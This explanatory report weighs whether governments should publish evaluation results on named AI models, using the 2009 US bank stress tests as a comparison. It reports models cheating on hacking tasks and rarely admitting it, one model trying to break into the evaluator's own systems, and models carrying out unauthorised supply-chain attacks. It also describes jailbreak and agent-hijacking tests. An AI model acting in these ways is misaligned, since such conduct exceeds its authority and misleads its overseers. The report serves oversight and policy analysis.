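# Publishing government evaluation results on individual AI models

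## Who tests AI models for governments and who sees the results

An evaluation of an AI model is a structured test of what the model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards stop it from helping with dangerous requests. Governments test the most capable models mainly because these models might help people break into computer networks or make biological and chemical weapons. The best-known government evaluators are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, a testing centre in the US Commerce Department. The European Union's AI Office has had legal powers to test models since August 2026.

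After a test, the evaluator has to decide who may read the result. During the financial crisis in 2009, US regulators faced a similar decision after testing 19 large banks, and they published each bank's results.

### What an evaluation measures

A capability test measures what a model can do when someone directs it to a task. One example is "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. To take it over, a model must complete 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In July 2026, British and American testers gave ten attempts to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack once, while the strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps. The simulated network has no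 human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders deliberately included a route through it. The testers therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone tells it to and gives it a way in.

For tests of this kind, the evaluators ran the US models with some safeguards switched off, because a refusal would hide what a model can do. The scores are therefore a maximum, and can be well above what an ordinary customer would get.

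A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get dangerous help from a model. CAISI ran one on GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese company, Z.ai, using 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage or writing attack code. The testers made each request plainly and then with a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get past a model's refusals, choosing the most effective of 30 publicly available jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests either way. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model never refused in ten longer tasks that required it to build a working attack on a piece of software but didn't mention malicious intent. A reader who saw only the first result would think the safeguards were much stronger than they are.

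Behaviour tests examine what a model does on its own initiative. UK AISI has tested for cheating, which it defines as reaching a goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. In its hacking exercises, a model must find a hidden string of characters by legitimate means, and an automated monitor then reads the full record of the model's reasoning and actions. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested attempted to cheat some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In one exercise, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases.

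An evaluation result usually starts as a score with an error range. On a set of hacking puzzles, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 39.3 ± 2.9 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 65.6 ± 2.8. The first number is the percentage of puzzles solved, and the number after the ± sign is the statistical uncertainty. The 26-point gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance. On a set of graduate-level science questions, though, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 ± 2.0 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 90.9 ± 2.0, which is too close to rank the two models.

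CAISI also combines the results of many tests into one score. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the lower-scoring model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), the higher-scoring one would solve it about ten times in eleven (odds of 10 to 1).

How a test is set up also affects the scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics questions when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai supplies for them.

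The last component is a written finding, in which the evaluator explains what the scores mean. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release, and that its overall capabilities resembled those of a US model from about six months earlier. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, which are the numbers that training produces. Most readers outside the field will read the written finding and skip the scores, so their understanding of the results depends heavily on words like "probably".

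### The evaluators and how they get access

UK AISI was founded in November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe the most advanced AI systems are. It gets models by agreement with developers. The UK government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with the institute, and UK AISI has a research partnership with Google DeepMind. In July 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that UK AISI was receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. He defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

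None of this gives AISI a legal right to access a model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. AISI had already lost access to new models in September 2026, when the White House asked the leading US developers to withhold them until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) reports that access was restored after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the reversal as a softer American stance on international safety work. If that stance hardened again, AISI would have no legal recourse.

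CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. It grew out of the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after a 2023 executive order. The Trump administration re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, its mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, including for hidden malicious behaviour.

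CAISI tests some models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* lists new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, that cover tests before and after release. CAISI can also test a model without an agreement if the model is available to download. It downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website and ran it on servers it controlled, so it did not need to get Z.ai's consent or even tell the company. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no federal agency or AI company has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, so its findings are not binding.

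The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, against companies that provide general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

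Before testing a model, the EU AI Office can require paperwork from the company, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The office may evaluate the model if the paperwork does not settle whether the company is complying with the EU AI Act, or to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. An alert from the Act's scientific panel is one likely trigger for a systemic-risk investigation. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission can request access to the model through an API (the interface through which software sends requests to a model) or by other means, including source code. The request must state its legal basis, its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusal. Article 92 contains no rule on whether the public will learn the results of an evaluation.

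### Bank capital, stress tests and confidential findings

A bank funds its lending partly with borrowed money, such as deposits, and partly with its owners' money, which is called its capital. Suppose a bank has made loans worth $100 and owes $92 to depositors and other lenders. Its capital is $8, so it can lose $8 on its loans before it owes more than it owns. A bank with more capital can absorb larger losses.

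A stress test is a supervisor's estimate of a bank's losses and remaining capital in a hypothetical severe downturn. The legal scholar Kathryn Judge describes the usual procedure in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*. The supervisor writes a scenario, such as a sharp rise in unemployment and a fall in asset prices. The bank hands over data on its loans and investments, and the supervisor's model calculates how they would perform. If a bank with $8 of capital would lose $5, it would have $3 left. If the supervisor requires $4, the bank has to find another dollar, usually by holding back dividends or cancelling share buybacks.

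Most of what supervisors learn about a bank never becomes public. Examiners go through loan files, question managers and give the bank a rating. In the United States, the examination report and the rating are normally confidential, and the bank may not disclose them. The worry is that depositors who read a bad report will withdraw their money and bring down a bank that might have recovered. Judge observes that bank regulators hesitate to reveal bad news unless they have the tools to contain the damage.

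### The possible audiences for a result

An evaluator with a finding about an AI model can let it travel a short way or a long way. In order of increasing reach, the possible audiences are:

1. **The evaluator alone.** The finding stays with the staff who ran the test and informs their next one.
2. **The developer.** The company that built the model learns of a weakness and can repair it, ideally before release. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives this as a regular use of AISI's work.
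3. **Other agencies.** AISI's findings also go to national security bodies and foreign counterparts. In the United States CAISI leads a taskforce on national security risks from AI which by May 2026 had members from more than ten agencies, according to NIST.
4. **The public, in aggregate.** The evaluator publishes a finding about many models together and identifies none. UK AISI, for example, found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Readers learn that safeguards vary enormously, but not which product has the weak ones.
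5. **The public, with the model named.** The evaluator publishes a model-level result, a finding tied to one identified model, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2.

This order can vary. A government that has tested a foreign open-weight model may well brief its own agencies without ever contacting the developer. The audience for an evaluator's findings can also shrink. Transformer reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* predicted that the centre would still test models and work with other agencies. Assessments of named models were appearing again by July, and NIST has since listed a notice on another Z.ai model, released in August.

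A developer's own report on its model, often called a system card or model card, differs from a government's because the developer chooses which tests to report and has a product to sell. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it as significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its own private software test. Z.ai had published no results for hacking ability or safeguards.

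A government's findings can also reach the public in a report that the company publishes. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, according to Transformer. On 30 November 2026 the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The announcement included no promise that AISI would publish what it found about each model.

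If governments regularly published evaluation results for individual models, a hospital could use them to choose a model, and a legislator could use them to check whether a company has fixed a known fault. The results could also help someone find the model that is easiest to misuse. Developers let AISI and CAISI test their unreleased models voluntarily, and may stop if the published findings name them.

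## Why US regulators released each bank's stress test results in 2009

In May 2009 US bank supervisors published estimated losses and capital needs for 19 named banks, information they usually kept secret. They judged that investors' uncertainty was doing more damage than bad news about particular banks would. They called the stress tests the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP).

### From the announcement to the results

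By early 2009 the government had already intervened heavily to support the banks. Congress had created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), a $700 billion rescue fund, and the Treasury had used it to buy shares in banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, had guaranteed new bank debt, a step that Brookings (2018) calls unprecedented.

Investors still didn't know how much the banks would lose on their loans. Bernanke (2009), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in his speech *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* that the loss of confidence came partly from the unusually wide range of loss rates that investors thought possible. Barr (2025), who worked at the Treasury in 2009, recalls in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* that investors assumed the worst and drove down bank share prices, which made it harder for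 banks to raise capital.

On 10 February the government announced the stress test and promised TARP money to any tested bank that could not raise enough capital privately. It gave few details. Dugan (2010), who headed the regulator of national banks, says in *The Stress Test Program One Year Later* that the announcement at first made things worse. For almost three months people speculated about which banks would survive, which would fail and which the government would nationalise. Some financial shares fell to record lows. In late February Bernanke told the Senate that banks would not pass or fail the test and that he saw no reason to nationalise any of them. The same week, the Treasury published its terms for providing capital.

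Each bank first estimated its own losses and revenues for 2009 and 2010 under two scenarios. In the harsher one, the economy shrank by 3.3 percent and house prices fell 22 percent in 2009, and unemployment averaged 10.3 percent in 2010, according to Ross, Rhee and Metrick in *Guarantees and Capital Infusions in Response to Financial Crises*. More than 150 examiners and analysts then reviewed the estimates, compared the banks and corrected assumptions they found too optimistic.

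To pass, a bank had to have common equity left at the end of 2010 equal to at least 4 percent of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Common equity is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. A broader measure of capital had to reach 6 percent.

Officials at the Federal Reserve disagreed about publishing results for individual banks. Tarullo's *Lessons from the Crisis Stress Tests* (2010), a speech by a Federal Reserve governor, reports that some of them feared significant harm to the weaker banks. If the government named a bank as short of capital, the bank might lose its lenders just as it sought new investors. Withholding the results was also risky because everyone knew about the tests, and investors would think the Treasury was hiding something, according to Kevin Jacques, a long-time Treasury employee turned finance professor, in Wagner's *Public scrutiny blunted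 bank stress tests* (2009), an Associated Press report.

The regulators released their methods on 24 April. The Federal Reserve (2009) and the other agencies released the results at 5 p.m. on 7 May, after the markets had closed. Analysts therefore had almost two weeks to examine the methods before the official results came out.

In the harsher scenario, the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion over the two years. Ten of them needed a total of $185 billion in additional capital. They had already covered about $110 billion of this, mostly by raising capital or signing contracts to do so, and still needed $75 billion.

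The regulators published a set of figures for each bank. Bank of America had common equity of $74.5 billion at the end of 2008, or 4.6 percent of its risk-adjusted assets. This was above the 4 percent minimum, but the bank would not have stayed above it in the harsher scenario, and it had to add $33.9 billion. PNC had the smallest shortfall, $0.6 billion.

The ten banks had 30 days to write a plan and six months to carry it out. By November they had added more than $77 billion of common equity, according to the Dallas Fed (2009). They did this by issuing new shares, selling businesses and converting preferred shares, which rank ahead of common shares, into common equity. The conversions improved the quality of the banks' capital but brought in no new cash.

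### Objections at the time

Some experts expected a public test to be lenient. Jaidev Iyer, a former head of risk management at Citigroup, told Wagner that the publicity "negates the whole point" of a stress test, because regulators know that tough action could endanger the banks. Officials had already said they would not let any of the 19 firms fail. Bradley Sabel, a former supervisor at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, thought public discussion had made it hard for regulators to be candid, and saw great value in keeping conversations between banks and examiners confidential. Others doubted that one set of scenarios could suit all the firms, which included an insurer and a car-loan company.

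The results allow a partial check on Iyer's prediction. More than half the banks fell short, and the assumed two-year loss rate on loans, 9.1 percent, was higher than in any two-year period since 1920. Two risk experts reviewed the test for *Stress Testing and Shoring Up Bank Capital* (2009), a report by the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress had set up to oversee TARP. They found the Federal Reserve's model reasonable and conservative, but the regulators had not released enough detail for anyone to rerun the test and had withheld the results of the milder scenario. The panel also noted that unemployment was on course to exceed the harsher scenario's figure for 2009, and recommended repeating the test if it did.

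Unemployment was higher and growth weaker than the scenario assumed. Yet Tarullo reports that by the end of 2009 the banks had lost less than half of what the test projected for two years. Dugan attributes this to the loss rates, which determined how severe the test was and were only loosely connected to the unemployment and growth figures. The test therefore seems to have been harsher than many critics thought, although government support for the economy probably also held losses down. Sabel's worry is harder to assess, because outsiders can't observe how candid a bank is with its examiners.

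### Why the release reassured investors

Tarullo gives three reasons why the release calmed investors. First, most investors found the results credible, partly because the regulators had explained their methods and partly because the results differed from bank to bank. If all 19 banks had done well, investors might have suspected a whitewash. Second, many investors had feared something worse. Third, the Treasury was ready to provide capital to any tested bank that could not raise it elsewhere.

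Bank of America's share price shows how much expectations mattered. On 6 May newspapers reported that the bank was about $34 billion short, and by midday its shares had risen 7.1 percent.

In *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (2010), Peristiani, Morgan and Savino of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York looked more systematically for the test's effects on share prices. They used an event study, which compares a share's actual return with the return predicted from the market's movement. If a bank's shares normally rise 1.2 percent when an index of financial shares rises 1 percent, but rise 5 percent on such a day, the remaining 3.8 percent is the abnormal return.

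The economists estimated each bank's normal pattern of returns from the year before the crisis, then added up its abnormal returns over three trading days around each of four events. They left out the car lender GMAC, which had no publicly traded shares. The table shows the average abnormal returns in percent, giving more weight to more valuable banks.

| Event in 2009 | Nine banks later found short of capital | Nine banks with enough capital |
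|---|---|---|
| Announcement of the test, 9–11 February | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Details of government help, 23–25 February | 16.8 | −0.1 |
| Release of methods, 23–27 April | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Release of results, 6–8 May | 10.1 | −2.2 |

The banks that turned out to be short of capital made their biggest gain in late February, more than two months before the results came out. Peristiani and colleagues infer that investors had already worked out which banks were short, since the news about government help mattered mainly to those banks. The smaller figures in the table are less reliable, and some change sign when every bank is given equal weight.

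In May these banks' shares rose again, even though the government had just confirmed that they needed more capital. A likely reason is that forecasters had expected a total shortfall of $100 billion to $200 billion, and the actual figure was $75 billion.

The economists then tested whether investors learned from the size of each bank's shortfall. On its own, the size did not explain how a bank's shares moved in May. But a large shortfall is bad news only if investors expected a smaller one, so the economists added the jump in each bank's shares in February as a stand-in for expectations. With this included, a larger shortfall went with a significantly lower return, and the two measures together explained about 62 percent of the variation in returns between banks. This suggests that investors knew which banks were short but not by how much. The finding rests on only 18 banks and on the assumption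 that the February jump is a good measure of what investors expected.

A share-price reaction shows that investors changed their minds about what a bank is worth to its shareholders, but not that the supervisors' loss estimates were accurate or that publishing them was good for the public. Shares can rise because investors expect the government to protect shareholders at taxpayers' expense, and the gains in February may partly reflect this. An event study also can't show what would have happened if the regulators had kept the results secret.

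### Whether to keep publishing after the crisis

In March 2010 the Federal Reserve had not yet decided whether to publish future stress tests, and Tarullo described three ways of doing so.

The boldest option was to repeat the 2009 approach regularly, publishing full details of the methods and a result for each bank. Tarullo thought this would probably bring the greatest benefits and the greatest risks. In calmer times, with no public capital on offer, news that a major bank might need more capital could cause needless instability, especially if investors read too much into one number. Publishing often might reduce this danger by giving investors fewer big surprises.

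The regulators could instead publish their methods, keep the results secret and require banks to disclose more about their own risks. Investors could then make their own assessments, and would have no single official number to overreact to. But the regulators would not have verified or standardised the banks' figures, so they would be less useful for comparing banks.

The most cautious choice was to publish the methods and a combined result for all the banks. Japan's Financial Services Agency did something similar after special inspections in 2002 and 2003, when it showed that it judged loan quality more strictly than the banks did. Many major banks then set aside more money for bad loans, and confidence in the banking system appeared to improve. However, investors may be unable to tell from a combined figure which banks are weak.

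Dugan argued a month later that the government should not make a habit of releasing each bank's results, as it had in 2009, and he expected it to keep future results confidential. But Congress required annual stress tests of large banks, and publication of the results, in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Federal Reserve did not release individual banks' results from its first annual capital review in 2011, but it began releasing them in 2012.

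*Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2015) studied nine US disclosure dates between 2009 and 2015. It pointed out that gains and losses can cancel out in ordinary event studies. If one bank's shares rise 4 percent after the results and another's fall 4 percent, the average is zero, even though investors learned something about both banks. The paper therefore averaged the size of the abnormal returns, regardless of their direction.

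By this measure, the tested banks' shares moved by an average of 2.75 percent over three days, significantly more than usual. The movements were larger than normal on all nine dates, and significantly so on seven. Trading volume also rose. Shares in large untested banks moved by 2.38 percent on average, which suggests that the results contained news about the whole industry. Flannery and colleagues also looked for signs that official results discourage private analysts from doing their own research, as some economic theory predicts, and found none.

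Regular disclosure therefore seems to have kept giving investors new information without causing the instability that Tarullo and Dugan feared. After 2009, the results had little effect on the cost of insuring against a bank's default. But Flannery and colleagues acknowledge that these years were fairly calm and few banks did badly. A similar release during a crisis could have had a different effect.

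Experts still disagree about how much to publish. When the Federal Reserve planned to withhold individual banks' results from its analysis of the Covid-19 shock, *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* (Schoenholtz, 2020) objected that disclosure is the main point of a supervisory stress test. *Stress Tests and Policy* (Feldberg and Metrick, 2021) advises caution about disclosing much more, because a very bad result could start a panic if a crisis were already approaching. Barr opposes the Federal Reserve's 2025 proposal to publish its full models but wants it to keep publishing each bank's results.

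### Europe's stress tests in 2010 and 2011

European regulators also named individual banks, but their first attempt raised confidence much less. In July 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors, a body of national regulators, published results for 91 banks. Only seven failed, with a combined capital shortfall of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed, but in November Ireland had to accept an €85 billion rescue package, largely because supporting its banks had cost the state so much. Feldberg (2024) told the US Congress that early efforts in other countries were not as good as the American one.

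The results were mild partly because of how the test treated government bonds. Investors worried that Greece and other countries might not repay their debts, but the test counted losses only on bonds that banks held for trading. It left out the much larger amounts that banks planned to keep until repayment, so a bank could pass even if investors' main worry about it was justified.

In 2011 a new agency, the European Banking Authority, published results for 90 banks. Eight fell short, again a small number, but the authority also released more than 3,000 figures on each bank, including its holdings of each country's government debt. Readers could now replace the official assumptions with their own. For example, if a bank held €4 billion of Greek bonds and the official test assumed a 20 percent loss, or €0.8 billion, a reader who expected a 50 percent loss could use €2 billion instead and recalculate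 the bank's capital.

This made the data useful even to people who didn't trust the official verdicts. They had reason to be distrustful, since the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed in July and needed a rescue in October. Flannery and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Ellahie which found that the 2011 release helped investors tell strong banks from weak ones, but increased uncertainty more broadly.

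### The backstop and other special conditions

The Treasury's 2009 offer of capital to banks that fell short was a backstop, meaning a remedy that is ready before bad results come out. In a paper for Microsoft's 2025 series on what AI testing can learn from other fields, Judge argues that this offer overcame the regulators' usual reluctance to reveal bad news. They were willing to run a realistic test because Congress had already provided $700 billion, which Judge calls "critical to the rigor and credibility of the exercise".

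Officials who took part in the test largely agree that the Treasury's backstop mattered. Dugan thought that without this money, publishing results for individual banks would have been very risky and possibly counterproductive. Barr says the backstop played a big role in the test's success. Share prices also support this view, since the weaker banks made their largest gains in the week the Treasury explained the terms of its help. But Bernanke commented on nationalisation that same week, and the study can't fully separate the two effects.

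The banks hardly used the backstop. Nine of the ten found private capital by the deadline, according to Barr. The tenth, GMAC, took TARP money. Flannery and colleagues count this as a use of the backstop, while Tarullo notes that the money came from a separate programme for the car industry. The promise of public capital may have reassured private investors so much that the banks didn't need it. Ross and colleagues raise the possibility that banks instead avoided the money because of its cost and the stigma of government help.

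The later US tests suggest that a backstop isn't always necessary. The Federal Reserve has published individual results for years without a standing fund like TARP, and none of the releases has caused a panic. But the banks had far more capital by then. A backstop probably matters most when investors already suspect serious problems.

Several other conditions in 2009 were unusual. The government already owned stakes in all but one of the 19 banks and had guaranteed some of their debt, so lenders had less reason to abandon a bank with a bad result. The results were better than investors had expected. The regulators could force the banks to take part and to fix any shortfall within six months. The remedy was also easy to specify because each shortfall was an amount of capital, such as KeyCorp's $1.8 billion.

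The regulators also tested all the banks at the same time, under the same assumptions, and published their methods before the results. None of this depended on a crisis, so AI evaluators could do the same.

A backstop would be harder to reproduce for AI, because a developer can't fix weak safeguards just by raising a known sum of money. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, the nearest equivalent is fixing the weakness before the evaluator publishes it. With an open-weight model, even an early fix offers little protection, because anyone who has already downloaded the model can keep using the old version.

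## What governments now publish about named AI models

Evaluators of AI models publish their results far less uniformly than US bank regulators did in 2009. They report on one model or one topic at a time, and how much they disclose depends partly on who built the model. The UK's AISI has published anonymized results, trends across many models, and findings about named models from leading US companies. CAISI's recent reports all focus on Chinese models, though they usually include scores for American ones.

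### Results without names

AISI published its first technical post in May 2024. It had tested leading models' abilities in hacking, chemistry, biology and multi-step tasks, as well as their safeguards, but it withheld the models' names. Readers could learn that a leading model had a weakness but not which model, so they couldn't avoid it or press its developer to fix the weakness.

In December 2025 AISI published something broader. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems, and AISI states that its purpose is to show trends and not to compare particular models or developers. The main results are these:

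- Models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time on average, compared with just over 10 percent in early 2024.
- On software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour, the best models' success rate rose from under 5 percent in late 2023 to over 40 percent by mid-2025.
- On simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025.
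- AISI found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested.

In one experiment, AISI asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with those who had only the internet. The confidence interval is 2.8 to 7.9, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. AISI doesn't name the models they used.

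Besides omitting model names, many of the charts plot only the best score so far, which hides lower scores from later models. Suppose one model scores 40 percent in March, a second scores 30 percent in April and a third scores 55 percent in June. The line stays at 40 until June and then jumps to 55, so the second model's score never appears. This is a sensible way to show how fast the most capable models are improving, but it would be a poor way to show the state of safeguards, because someone who wants dangerous help can pick the model with the weakest ones.

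AISI also keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse.

### Findings in developers' own reports

Developers publish some of AISI's findings about safeguards, as in the cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. AISI's own index of posts lists no safeguard test of any of these models.

This arrangement gives readers the model's name and some of its weaknesses. But the company controls the wording and can leave out an embarrassing result, and outsiders have no official version to check the company's account against. By contrast, regulators published the official figures from the bank stress tests themselves.

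A practical argument for going through the developer comes from cybersecurity, where people who find a flaw in a program often tell its maker before they tell the public, so that the maker can fix it first. In September 2025 AISI published work with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on adapting this practice to AI safeguards.

### AISI's findings about named models

AISI began naming models well before 2026. With its American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute, it published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. The institutes tested both models before release. In November 2025 AISI published alignment tests of three Claude models, including an unreleased version of Opus 4.5. These tests examine whether a model acts as its developer and users intend.

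Findings about named models became frequent in 2026. In spring, AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had improved significantly on simulated multi-step attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI also uses 95 narrower hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty.

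In July UK AISI compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with closed models, whose developers don't release the parameters. The open models' hacking ability matched that of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. UK AISI based the earlier figure on internal tests from 2025, so it later publishes some results that it did not publish at first.

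The July test of cheating gives the clearest comparison between US companies. AISI ran each of five models 475 times, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists their cheating rates.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
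| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

With 475 runs, each rate has a sampling error of roughly 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points if the runs were independent. The order of the three OpenAI models, and of the two Anthropic models, could therefore easily be due to chance. But OpenAI's models cheated in 12.7 percent of runs on average and Anthropic's in about 8.5 percent, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Runs on the same task may have similar results, though, which would make the uncertainty larger.

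When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, the models called their actions wrong less than half the time. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, and AISI attributes the differences between models to how each developer trains them. This is a criticism of identifiable companies whose cooperation AISI needs.

AISI later published other unwelcome findings. On 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. AISI also disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its own routine tests. On 23 October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack in that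 incident.

AISI's 2026 index entries on named general-purpose models cover hacking or behaviour. None includes results on how well such a model can help with biological or chemical weapons. AISI's public evidence on this is mostly in the aggregate report, where no developer can be held accountable for the results.

### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directs CAISI to research the most advanced Chinese models and publish evaluations of them.

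The first report came out on 30 September 2025. CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that when testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models.

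CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the attacker's instructions than agents built on leading US models. NIST's summary doesn't give the underlying rates. The ratio could mean 12 percent against 1 percent, or 60 percent against 5 percent, and a company deciding whether to use the model would need to know which. The summary also quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the report showed "American AI dominates".

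In November 2025 CAISI evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, and published the results in December. It judged the model the most capable from a Chinese developer at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. On one set of hacking exercises both models scored 40.0 percent, against 73.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5. On a set of advanced school mathematics problems, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1 percent and GPT-5 scored 91.8. CAISI also measured political censorship, and found that the model's answers to questions in Chinese agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7 percent in English.

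The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, is the clearest example of what a government result can add to a developer's own. According to DeepSeek's figures, the model matched US models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The difference came largely from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including a software test that CAISI keeps private. CAISI says it chose its tests before seeing the results.

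CAISI gave V4 Pro a combined score of 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. On CAISI's scale, that 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 93 percent of the time.

However, CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less to run than a US model of similar ability on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, it ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. In the 2025 report, CAISI had found DeepSeek's models more expensive than comparable US ones.

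The GLM-5.2 assessment is the most detailed of these documents. Its 21 pages describe CAISI's tests, settings and statistical methods, and give scores for named American models alongside the Chinese one. The table shows the scores on three of the tests, in percent. The statistical uncertainty is about 1 point either way on ExploitBench and 2.5 to 4.5 points on the other two.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
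|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks from known browser flaws | 21.4 | 40.7 | 38.1 | 57.2 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| FrontierScience: olympiad science problems | 74.5 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 83.0 |

Although the report is nominally about a Chinese product, it also gives scores for individual American models. It identifies Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 as Anthropic models and shows that Mythos Preview was much better at building attacks.

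CAISI's conclusions about security were mixed. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2, which seemed more resistant than other Chinese open-weight models. But the model answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models did. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result does not show how much the model would help someone trying to make a weapon.

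CAISI did not test Z.ai's online service, where safeguards may work differently. It also did not test copies of the model with the built-in refusals removed, although it warns that users can remove them from any open-weight model.

### The June 2026 directive

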